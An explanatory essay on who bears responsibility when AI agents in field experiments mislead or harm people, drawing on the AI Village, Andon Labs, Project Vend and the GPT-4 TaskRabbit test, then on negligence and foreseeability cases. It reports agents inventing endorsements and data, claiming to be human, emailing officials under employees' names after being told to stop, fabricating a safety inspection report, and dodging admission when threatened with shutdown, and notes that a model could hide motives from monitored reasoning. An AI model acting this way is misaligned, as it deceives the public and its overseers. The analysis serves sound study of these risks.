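# Experimenters' responsibility for unplanned lies and harms by their AI agents

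## Field experiments with AI agents and the people involved

In a field experiment with an AI agent, a program built on a language model pursues a goal among real people and organisations, mostly without human help. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, so that its output can send an email, fill in a form, publish a post or pay a bill, and it can keep doing so for hours or weeks. Companies, charities, university groups and hobbyists run these experiments to learn what agents can do and how they behave without human direction.

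Some of the agents have misled or pestered the people they dealt with, though no human told them to. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that invented endorsements in emails to charities, and Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes one that billed strangers for work it had never done. The obvious candidate for responsibility is the experimenter, meaning whoever sets the agent's goal, gives it access to accounts and money, and can switch it off.

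### How a run works

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes how agents operate in the AI Village, a public experiment that a charity has run every weekday since April 2025 and that now has more than fifteen agents. A server sends the model a prompt containing a description of its situation and tools, the agent's own notes, and the latest events. The model replies in a fixed format that names a tool and how to use it, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing some text, or posting a message. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot of the agent's computer, and sends the model a new prompt that includes the screenshot. This cycle repeats until the session ends.

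The software that does all this around the model is called the scaffold, and it supplies memory, tools, scheduling and default instructions. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, divides an agent slightly differently, into the model, the harness (instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files and websites it can reach). The agent's behaviour depends on all four, so a well-trained model can still do damage through a tool with overly broad permissions.

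A model can take in only so much text at once, so about every forty actions the Village scaffold prompts each agent to write down what it will need later. The agent then starts afresh with those notes in its prompt, and has to shorten them when they grow too long. A mistake in the notes reappears in every later prompt until the agent rewrites them without it.

Scaffolds can also start an agent without a message from a human. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran their agents on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. By default, it runs the agent every thirty minutes with a checklist. On every turn, it also adds several text files to the prompt, including persona files that describe who the agent is and how it should behave. The agent can edit these files, including its own operating instructions. The agents in this study seldom used this freedom, and most of what they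 did began with a message from a human, perhaps partly because the scheduling software kept failing.

Experimenters usually state the agent's goal in a sentence or two of plain English. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address, a small iPhone app with 61 existing users, a bank account holding $250, and a card with another $100. It had twenty-four hours to follow the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent made 1,129 tool calls, which nobody at Bottleneck Labs chose individually.

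Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* leaves even the business idea to the models. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the research group started fifteen businesses on 30 November 2026. Each had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser, email, and the ability to start more agents. Even the Village, with all its agents, costs only about $10,000 a month to run. Some hobbyists can therefore afford such experiments, so the question of responsibility concerns them as well as companies.

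### Who chooses, who can see, who can stop it

Suppose that Ines, a programmer, has built a free website that plans coach trips for schools, and she wants to find out whether an agent could attract users. She rents a model from a large AI company and downloads an open-source scaffold to her own computer. She opens an email account for the agent, gives it a prepaid card with $200 on it, types, "Get fifty schools using this site by the end of the month," and lets it run for two weeks. On the fourth day, the agent writes to a headteacher that twelve schools in the county already plan their trips with the site, when in fact none do.

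Ines is the experimenter. The company that trained the model is the model developer, and whoever wrote the scaffold is the scaffold builder. All of them made choices that led to that email.

| | Chooses | Can see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What the model learns in training, including how readily it pauses to ask; the terms of use | The text passing through its servers, mixed in with every other customer's; not whether twelve schools use the site | Ines's access to the model |
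| Scaffold builder | Default instructions, how memory works, how often the agent wakes, whether an email needs a human's approval | Nothing, when Ines runs the software on her own computer | Nothing in this run; only the defaults of the next version |
| Experimenter | The wording of the goal, the persona file, the accounts, the card, whom the agent may write to, how long it runs | Every prompt, action and email, if she reads the log | The whole run at any moment, but not an email already sent |

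The headteacher is the affected person here. He chose nothing, saw one email, and could at most delete it.

Knowledge and control are divided among different parties. The model developer may know from its own tests that the model embellishes when it has something to promote, but it doesn't know that Ines is using the model with schools, and Ines may not know about the embellishing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds the same split across AI products generally: users know best what they will do with a system but may know nothing of weaknesses that arose earlier in the supply chain, and no single party controls the whole chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), in its analysis of the EU's AI Act, argues that model companies cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone has put the model into a particular scaffold with particular tools. It also holds that some risks,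 such as prohibited content, are best dealt with in the model itself.

Some of the choices are easy to overlook because they are made before the experiment begins. The model developer, rather than Ines, largely decided during training how often her agent would stop to ask her something. Anthropic trains its Claude models on ambiguous situations and rewards them for pausing, and it reports that Claude checks in with its user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

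The same people can also run an experiment and maintain the software behind its agents. The Village's organisers maintain their own scaffold, and Andon Labs ran its fifteen businesses on its own platform, Pion. Such experimenters cannot blame default settings chosen by someone else. Ines could do so to some extent, although she had the chance to read the defaults before starting her experiment.

### Unplanned, unforeseen, unforeseeable

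"I never meant this to happen" is usually true, and it settles less than people think.

A harm is unplanned when nobody intended it. For example, Ines knows that an unsolicited email will annoy some headteachers, but she doesn't want to annoy them, and their annoyance doesn't help her project.

A harm is unforeseen when the experimenter did not expect it. For example, suppose Ines sets no limit on messages per school, and the agent sends one school nine reminders in a day. The harm is unforeseen because she never considered that this could happen, although she would have realized it could with five minutes' thought.

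A harm is unforeseeable when even a careful person would not have expected it. For example, the agent might send a polite, truthful email to a school whose mail server has a fault that nobody knows about, and the message might wipe the school's calendar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a similar case, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They clearly caused the explosion, but it is open to dispute whether they are to blame for it.

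A harm is "unplanned" if the experimenter didn't intend it and "unforeseen" if she didn't expect it. She may have failed to expect it only because she didn't think about what could go wrong, so of the three terms, only "unforeseeable" indicates anything about how careful she was.

The claim about the twelve schools was unplanned and, as the story goes, unforeseen, but it is harder to say whether it was unforeseeable. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, warn that agents may take dangerous shortcuts that developers might be unable to anticipate, and Ines could quote them in her defence. Still, someone who could never have guessed the number twelve might have guessed that an agent told to win users would exaggerate the product's merits. A harm of this sort is foreseeable in kind, meaning that a careful person could expect the general type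 without the details.

### Five ways of being responsible

The word "responsible" causes at least as much confusion as "unforeseen". Most modern treatments start from a list of its senses by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini, 2013) explains the main entries with the example of a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The guest caused the breakage, but a host who asks who is responsible wants to know whose fault it was, and perhaps who is going to pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI systems and attaches conditions to each entry. For agents and experimenters, five senses need to be separated.

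- Having caused something. It is enough to be one cause among several. The test that Porter and colleagues suggest is whether a thing was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Ines's goal passes, and the model's training and the scaffold's defaults very probably do too.
- Being to blame. The person must have been a cause, must have been able to choose otherwise, must have been in a position to foresee the result, and must have fallen short of the care or respect that people owe each other.
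- Being legally liable. For negligence, in common-law countries such as England and the United States, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lay within the duty's scope. The law sometimes makes people pay without any fault of their own, as when an employer answers for an employee's wrong (vicarious liability).
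- Holding a duty of care. This one looks forward. It comes with a role and exists before anything has gone wrong. Ines has had it, morally if not always legally, since she handed over the email account.
- Owing repair: correcting the false statement, returning money, making good a loss, apologising.

Neither work lists repair separately, though Tognazzini mentions compensation alongside blame. Repair should have its own entry because the person best able to put things right may have done nothing wrong.

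According to Porter and colleagues, causing a harm is necessary but never sufficient for blame or legal liability. Blame also depends on conditions about choice, foresight and care, so showing that an experimenter's agent did something does not by itself show that she is to blame.

If Ines had been careful throughout in the wiped calendar case, she would still have caused the loss, since without her run there would have been no email, but she would not be to blame for it. A negligence claim would probably fail, because she owed the schools a duty of care and met it. She would plausibly still owe repair, at least a prompt account of what hit the server and perhaps an afternoon's help rebuilding the calendar. She would be behaving badly if she dismissed the loss as not her fault, even though she would be right about the fault.

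Most kinds of responsibility don't apply to the agent itself. Porter and colleagues allow that software can be a cause and can have tasks, but it is not a legal person, and they deny that it is a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They also warn that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, while people further up the chain escape it. Ines is the nearest human here, but unlike a safety driver, she also decided to do the run and chose its purpose.

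### Why an experiment is different

Ines didn't tell her agent to lie or know that it would. What does she owe the headteacher now, and what did she owe him before the run began? One could answer that she owes him nothing because she did nothing wrong, or that she owes him everything because it was her agent. Another, uncomfortable possibility is that nobody in the chain is fairly to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

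Experimenters run an agent to learn what it will do, so they treat surprising behaviour as a result, whereas a business that uses an agent to answer its customers would treat it as a defect. Binksmith says that the Village's organisers "strongly avoid intervening" and typically send between one and four steering messages in a twenty-hour week. When the agents wander far from their goal, the organisers often leave them alone to see how far they will go. This makes sense as research, because the organisers would learn very little about agents if they corrected every wrong turn.

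Part of this helps Ines. Somebody has to find out how agents behave among real people, and fixed benchmarks will not show it, so Gabriel and colleagues call for dynamic, real-world tests. It is better to learn that an agent invents endorsements from a two-week trial with a few dozen schools than from a product that writes to every school.

The other considerations count against the experimenter. She can't plead surprise for long, because she ran the trial to find out what would happen. The headteacher had not agreed to take part, whereas the twenty researchers who probed the agents in the Shapira study knew what they were dealing with. An experimenter also usually has a fuller record than a business would keep, because she runs the trial to get one. She may not read all of it, though. Binksmith admits that the Village's organisers never look into or notice a great deal of what its agents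 produce.

Experimenters can restrict what an agent does and still run an experiment. Village agents now need a human's approval before they contact a stranger, and the organisers grant it only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the rule after watching agents overrate or ignore the value of their messages to recipients. Andon Labs, by Faisal's account, banned cold outreach altogether. Both experiments continued and produced plenty to study, although such restrictions reduce what experimenters can learn about the messages agents send to strangers.

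## What experimental agents have falsely told people, and whether it was lying

The AI Village's organisers did not at first require approval for messages to strangers. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Tekofsky found that most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

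### How a refusal became an endorsement

The charity emails began with the goal "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool for checking which benefits a person may be eligible for, and the other Claudes joined it in promoting the tool to aid organisations. Only Heifer International, an American charity that works against hunger, replied. One staff member answered Opus 4.1 and another answered Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the agents down.

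Opus 4.1 understood that Heifer had refused. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer's polite reply showed engagement, and that its staff had therefore read and reviewed the tool. The staff had written only that they could not accept the request and that their selection process was complicated. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", the marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.

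The claim then grew as the agents sent more emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, though another Village agent, o3, had done that. In one email the supposed tester was Heifer's Senior Director. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and added one or two more organisations that were supposedly about to start using it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had seemed the most truthful agent in the Village until then, credited Heifer with noticing the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. After dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 was claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

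These claims grew partly as rumours ordinarily do. Haiku 4.5 had no reply of its own from Heifer and no particular reason to doubt a colleague's report. But while writing, the agents added claims about adoption, addiction programmes and worldwide deployment that went well beyond anything in that report.

The emails to journalists are harder to excuse as rumour, because nobody had passed on a misleading report. The agents' goal this time was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle, so they built a copy of Connections, a *New York Times* word game, and wrote to reviewers and podcast hosts about it. Most of the agents were accurate at first but became less so after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game as a classroom warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials and player numbers. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations were using the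 game nationwide. Sonnet 4.5 falsely claimed from the outset to have followed one reviewer's channel for years.

The other companies' models wrote far less. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each, and o3 sent none. GPT-5's emails repeated the Heifer claim and contained made-up endorsements, while Gemini's were truthful. Tekofsky calls Gemini the most honest agent in the Village. That may be right, but seven emails are weak evidence, because most of the Claudes were also accurate in their first game emails. GPT-5's seven emails are more informative, because they show the same habit in another company's model after very little writing.

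Agents told some of the falsehoods to people watching the experiment. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and had Instagram and Google pages for its online shop, until a fan pointed out that none of this was true. When viewers asked for the result of a vote on whether o3 should keep leading the agents' event planning, o3 announced without checking that it had won, although nine of the thirteen votes had gone against it.

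### Agents that passed for people

The best-known case of an AI system claiming to be human came earlier, in 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) reproduces the exchange. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should make up an excuse rather than reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it was not a robot but had a vision impairment. According to Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, the worker did as asked.

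The prompt published by the Alignment Research Center shows that the testers decided the model should hire a human, although people often tell the story as if the model decided this itself. The testers set it the task of hiring someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a puzzle-solving service, and gave it the login for a TaskRabbit account. They also gave it the details of a debit card with $250 on it, according to a critical essay, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*. The model could not use web pages properly. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, another essay on the same site, quotes the testers' note that a researcher simulated a browser by accepting the model's commands to click, type and describe the page. The model came up with the excuse itself, but the testers had told it in the prompt that it could not process images. "I have a vision impairment" was therefore a distorted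 version of something true, while "I'm not a robot" was simply false.

In spring 2025, an agent claimed to be human to people who knew it was an AI. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad. On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. That night it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. In the morning it said it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

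Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius repeatedly tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which security said someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It repeated this explanation to staff and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. Claudius's instructions clearly identified it as a digital agent, but they were wrong on other points, such as whether it was communicating by email or on Slack, a workplace chat service. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees who knew what Claudius was, so its claim to be a person misled none of them.

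The Village's early agents made a milder version of the same mistake. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, by the Village's organisers at AI Digest, describes agents that planned events and experiments as though they would attend in person.

By 2026 Andon Labs was running businesses that dealt with members of the public who did not know about the experiment. It leased a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human name. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did so again under another colleague's name. Mona also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed a sketch it had drawn without having seen the street, which the police sent back.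 In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objects that people like these officials had never opted into the experiment.

Two other Andon Labs agents withheld the fact that they were AI but did not deny it. Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco, advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It did not always mention that it was an AI. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes its reasoning that doing so in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna did tell applicants who asked directly. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founders watched the hiring and did not intervene.

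The other agent, Bengt, hired a man to assemble a gym, phoned him with instructions and watched him through a camera. It didn't tell him about the camera or that it was an AI. In its own account, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs treats both omissions as mistakes to correct next time. The worker had guessed that Bengt was an AI because it sounded like a bot on the phone. He had no complaints, and Bengt had paid him ten times the minimum wage.

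### Tools, documents and payments that did not exist

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers its agents running seven office vending machines with more than 500 users, mostly at AI companies whose staff enjoyed trying to trick the agents. In nearly all the deception it describes, the agent makes something up to please the person asking.

An agent running on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. No such script existed, but when the employee asked for its name and inputs, the agent provided both. The employee then accused the agent of lying and raised the possibility of shutting it down. The agent offered to stop using the script but never admitted that it didn't exist. Another agent, running on a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team and gave each member a full name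 when the questioner asked for names.

The same small model produced the most serious item in the collection. An Andon Labs employee asked it for the vending machine's latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent replied with a made-up link and a summary in which it claimed that the wiring was compliant and there were no fire hazards. It also said it had emailed the full document, though it had no way to send email.

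Agents have also made unrealistic promises. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost a dollar, and confirmed to one customer that this included a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold another customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It cancelled the Happy Hour orders after someone asked whether the scheme was financially viable. A later instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius, too, had been promising over-optimistic delivery times until its handlers made it check them first.

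No agent in a shop, café or hiring experiment is documented to have taken a stranger's money under false pretences, but several came close. For a time, Claudius told customers, who were staff, to pay into an account it had hallucinated on the payment app Venmo. The Bottleneck Labs agent went further by billing strangers for work it had never done, which is an attempt to get money on a false basis whether or not anyone pays. Two doctors buying mugs from Luna's shop spent about two weeks dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken, which was bad service but not a false pretence.

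A dispute from March 2026 is harder to classify. An agent called Lobsty Klawfman used RentAHuman, a site where agents can hire people, to hire a content creator in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like…*, reports that the agent wrote that it had paid $270, while the worker complained that he had received nothing for two days' work. The agent's anonymous human handlers said they had sent the payment and suggested that the site might be at fault. If the payment was never sent, the agent told the worker something false about his wages, but nobody outside the transaction can tell. According to Futurism, a reporter who accepted a flower-delivery job through the same site found it was a marketing stunt for an AI startup. In that case, the pretence seems to have been a human idea.

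AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists the story of an agent that borrowed 5,000 units of play money from a stranger, bet all of it on tennis and refused to pay it back. The agent broke its promise by refusing, but that doesn't show that the promise was false when the agent made it.

Newer models do worse things in simulated shops, where the customers and suppliers are software. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Its successor, Opus 5, invented competitors' quotes while bargaining with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Nobody lost anything in either test, but the tests suggest that better models won't solve the problem, and that there may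 have been no real victim so far partly because few agents have had real customers.

### What counts as a lie

On the usual philosophical definition, someone lies when they state something they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. The lie doesn't have to succeed, so the emails that bounced are as relevant here as the ones that arrived.

Someone who says something false but believes it is mistaken rather than lying. Agents can become mistaken in a distinctive way, which Tekofsky traced in o3. o3 had a blank memory and was told to open a Twitter account. It got stuck and proposed a made-up account name and password as placeholders. When an agent later shortens its notes, it can easily leave out that the name was a placeholder, and it then passes on the invented name as fact. o3 did this much more than the other agents.

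Confabulation is saying something false without having known that it was false. Doctors use the word for patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with invented events and sincerely offer them as recollections. In a language model, it means a fluent false statement, without evidence that the model represents it as false. Claudius's claims about Sarah at Andon Labs fit this well. Claudius gained nothing from her, and it defended her existence to the one group certain to know that she wasn't real.

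The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes another sort of speaker, who says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it's true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it. Some of what a bullshitter says may be true, as when a job applicant writes "I have long admired your company" to forty companies and does admire one or two of them.

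Deception is broader than lying, because people can also mislead with a true sentence or by saying nothing. No one has reported Luna telling applicants anything false about itself, but it left something out, for the stated reason that applicants might otherwise lose interest. A human recruiter who hid an unattractive fact for that reason would be deceiving people to some degree.

### Did the agents know better?

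Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. One can still search an agent's records for the kind of evidence that would show a human had lied. The best evidence would be a written admission. Without one, it would help to show that the speaker had the correct information at hand when making the false statement.

Three cases have the strongest claim to be called lies by experimental agents. The clearest is the GPT-4 test, in which the model wrote that it should conceal what it was and make up an excuse, and then did so. The fake safety inspection is almost as clear, because the agent reasoned at some length about the missing document before writing, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." The third is Mona's emails to the licensing department, since its reason for using an employee's name only makes sense if officials would take the name as real.

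Some of these cases are better evidence than others of how agents treat the public. The GPT-4 exchange was part of a test that humans had assembled piece by piece. In the inspection case, the questioner worked for Andon Labs and kept asking for a document that he could have known was missing. Only Mona was dealing with outsiders as part of its normal business.

In the case of the Village emails, by contrast, the organisers had run sixteen models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had not found one instance of an agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. Tekofsky notes that other experiments have caught models doing this, though rarely. The lack of such instances is some evidence against lying, but it covers only what agents write down. Andon Labs, which has its agents output summaries of their reasoning, concedes that a more capable model could work out that humans monitor this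 text and keep its real motives out of it.

One agent, Opus 4.1, certainly had access to the truth. Its notes, which the scaffold put into every prompt, recorded both that Heifer had rejected the tool and that Sonnet 4.5 regarded Heifer as social proof. Nothing in the notes reconciled the two. Tekofsky suggests that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. A human fundraiser who wrote "deploying globally" with the refusal letter on the desk would struggle to convince anyone of the same explanation. But the fundraiser would have had to remember the letter and ignore it, and Opus 4.1's records don't show it doing that.

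Sonnet 3.7's reasoning for including the player numbers was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This covers the numbers' purpose in the email but not what the actual numbers are, which makes it a clear example of the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described. Most of the invented teachers, healthcare organisations and endorsements look like the same thing, so "indifference to truth" describes these emails better than "lying" does.

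### Deception without a liar

If that is right, it may be that nobody lied. Ines did not know about the agent's email to the headteacher about twelve schools, and so did not lie. If the agent resembled the Village's, it was completing a promotional email with the sort of sentence that such emails contain. The headteacher was still left with a false belief that happened to suit Ines's project.

Some people would call this deception regardless of what went on inside the model. On their view, an agent deceives if it produces false beliefs in others in a pattern that reliably serves its goal. Biologists use the word this way for harmless flies with wasp stripes, without supposing that the flies intend anything. Tekofsky leans toward this view, noting that people would object to such self-serving falsehoods from a human, intentional or not. The emails about Heifer do show such a pattern. Random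 mistakes should have gone both ways, with some emails making Heifer's answer sound ruder than it was, but Tekofsky reports none that did. Requiring proof of intent would also excuse every agent whose reasoning is brief, which would reward model developers and experimenters for keeping poor records.

The main objection is that a falsehood can serve a goal without being told for that purpose. Promotional emails are full of testimonials and user numbers, so a model that has learned from a great many of them will tend to write such claims when asked to promote something, whether or not it has facts to support them. The Village provides good evidence for this reading, because its agents make things up when it hurts them as well as when it helps. In the same fortnight, the same agents invented most of the addresses they were writing to. An agent trying to win over charities by deceit would surely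 have made certain that the charities got the emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro also repeatedly blamed software bugs for its own failure to press the right buttons, and gave up on tasks as a result.

Both sides have a point, and they are mostly answering different questions. The cause matters for fixing the model, because a model that fills in blanks needs a different remedy from one that calculates what a charity will believe, but to protect the charity it is enough to know that the errors lean in a predictable direction. An experimenter who knows this and runs the agent anyway deceives the charity even if the agent isn't lying, just as a dealer deceives a buyer by selling a car with a fuel gauge he knows always reads full. The functional view is therefore more useful for judging experimenters than for judging agents. It identifies what an experimenter has to watch for without requiring a theory of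 machine belief, though calling the agent a liar would draw attention away from the experimenter.

### What each kind of falsehood does to the listener

The false statements in these cases are of four kinds: invented facts and credentials, claims to be human, promises the agent cannot keep, and false grounds for payment. A single email can contain more than one kind. The distinction matters because each kind does different damage, and most of that damage depends little on whether anyone lied.

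An invented fact or credential leads people to make decisions based on false information. A charity worker deciding whether to try the benefits tool would reasonably give a lot of weight to a claim that Heifer had tested it, and could skip some checks as a result. If the tool had faults, they would harm the people relying on it to find out about their benefits, who never saw the email. The false claims also harm Heifer, because the agents used its name, and in one email the authority of its Senior Director, to endorse a product it had turned down twice. The made-up safety inspection could have been worse than any of the emails, because a person who has read that a machine poses no fire hazard stops looking for one.

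An AI that falsely claims to be human takes away people's choice about whom to deal with. The TaskRabbit worker had asked outright whether the client was a robot, and might have refused to help a program past a barrier meant to stop programs. Compared with how they treat software, people also make more allowances for a human correspondent, answer sooner and are more likely to assume that somebody can later be held to what was said. Mona's reasoning relied on these differences. Mona also wronged the real employees whose names it used, by making them appear to have sent a licensing authority statements they had never seen. Luna's silence did less harm because applicants who asked got a true answer, but those who didn't think to ask gave up part of a day for an interview they might have declined. Claudius's claim to be wearing a blazer deceived nobody, but Anthropic is concerned that a similar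 episode could distress less well-informed customers.

A promise that cannot be kept harms people when they act on it. Someone who expects a delivery on Thursday stays at home or doesn't buy the thing elsewhere. The customer with the one-dollar Cybertruck was plainly joking and lost nothing by the cancellation, but a believable promise does more damage because a sensible person would act on it. Promises also complicate the definition of lying, since a speaker can make one sincerely and still have no means of keeping it. An agent with no body and no authority over the budget is nearly always in that position. People can rely on its promises only if the experimenter chooses to honour them or is legally obliged to.

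Taking money on a false basis causes the most obvious kind of loss, and usually the easiest to reverse if the experimenter has the money. If the Venmo account that Claudius made up had belonged to somebody, customers would have paid a stranger, the shop would have had nothing to refund, and the customers would have had to rely on the stranger to return the money. A false bill takes up the recipient's time even if they refuse to pay, because they have to work out whether they owe it, and a small firm that gets many invoices may find it easier to pay.

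## Whether an open-ended agent's lies can be foreseen

The experimenters behind these cases could all offer the unforeseeability defence, which is that they didn't tell the agent to make anything up and couldn't have known that it would.

1. Nobody has to guard against something that even a careful person in their position could not have expected.
2. Someone who gives an agent an open-ended goal leaves the agent to pick the means, and there are far too many possible means for anyone to list.
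3. So nobody could have expected the particular lie that the agent went on to tell.

If so, the experimenter had no duty to guard against that lie and did nothing wrong by letting it through.

This view has merit. People could not do even ordinary things if they had to guard against everything that might conceivably happen. Agents choose their own means, which is why people use them. Ines, the programmer with the school trips website, asked for fifty schools. She did not choose the headteacher, the day or the number twelve, and if she ran the same agent again with the same instructions, it would probably write different things to different people.

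Even the companies that train the models can fail to predict what they will do. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing did not lead it to expect four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. Nobody can reasonably expect a programmer with a prepaid card to do better. Ines also had some reason to trust the agent, since model developers train their models to be honest. An employer who hires someone with good references doesn't normally expect them to lie to customers.

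### Expecting the kind of harm

One can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because a careful person can guard against lies without foreseeing the particular one. A restaurant should refrigerate raw chicken even though it can't predict which customer would otherwise fall ill, or when.

Courts have long argued about how much of a harm a person must have been able to foresee to be liable for it. Their rules are the most fully developed answer available, but they do not automatically apply to an agent's lies, because most of the leading cases concern physical injury or damage, and negligence law often gives less protection against false statements.

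*Wagon Mound (No. 1)* is the case that helps Ines most. In 1951, the crew of the ship Wagon Mound carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where a repair firm was welding. The firm's manager stopped work, made enquiries, concluded that the oil would not burn on open water, and let the welding resume. Hot metal later fell from the wharf and apparently lit cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that they did not have to pay for the fire. They could have expected the oil to foul the wharf, as it did, but this did not make them liable for the fire. An earlier English rule had made careless people pay for every direct consequence,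 however surprising.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate*, decided by the House of Lords two years later, points the other way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the eight-year-old fell in and was severely burned. Nobody would have predicted the explosion, but the workers could have predicted that a child would play with a lamp and burn himself. The Lords held that this was enough for liability, because the injury was of a foreseeable kind even though it happened in an unexpected way.

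American courts often reach similar results by asking whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct careless. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, limits liability to such harms. In its best-known example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, so the hunter is not liable for her injured toe. New York's highest court applied this reasoning in *Di Ponzio v. Riordan* (1997). A filling station had not made its customers switch off their engines, and a car left running rolled backwards into another customer. The court rejected his claim against the station because drivers are meant to switch off their engines at petrol pumps to prevent fires.

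This test is the most useful of the three for agents because it starts with why the conduct was careless. Ines was careless to let an agent promote her site to hundreds of schools with nobody reading the messages, because the agent might tell the schools things that weren't true. That happened to the headteacher who believes that twelve local schools use the site, so his case looks much more like the boy's burns than the fire in the harbour.

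### How broadly to describe the kind

Whether an agent's lie is foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes the harm. Nearly every lie is foreseeable if the kind of harm is "false statement", but none is if it is as specific as "false claim that twelve schools in the county use a coach trip website".

Courts have never settled how broadly to describe the harm that must be foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked a lid into a bath of extremely hot molten salt. Anyone might have feared a splash, but none did any harm. A minute or two later, the lid reacted with the heat and the salt erupted over a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that an eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash, although either would have burned the man with hot liquid. That is hard to reconcile with the case of the boy in the manhole. In *Jolley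 v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotting boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. It fell on one of them and paralysed him. The judges disagreed about little except how to describe the accident the council should have expected. The Court of Appeal thought the council need only have expected children to climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords thought it should have expected children to meddle with the boat and get hurt, so the boy won.

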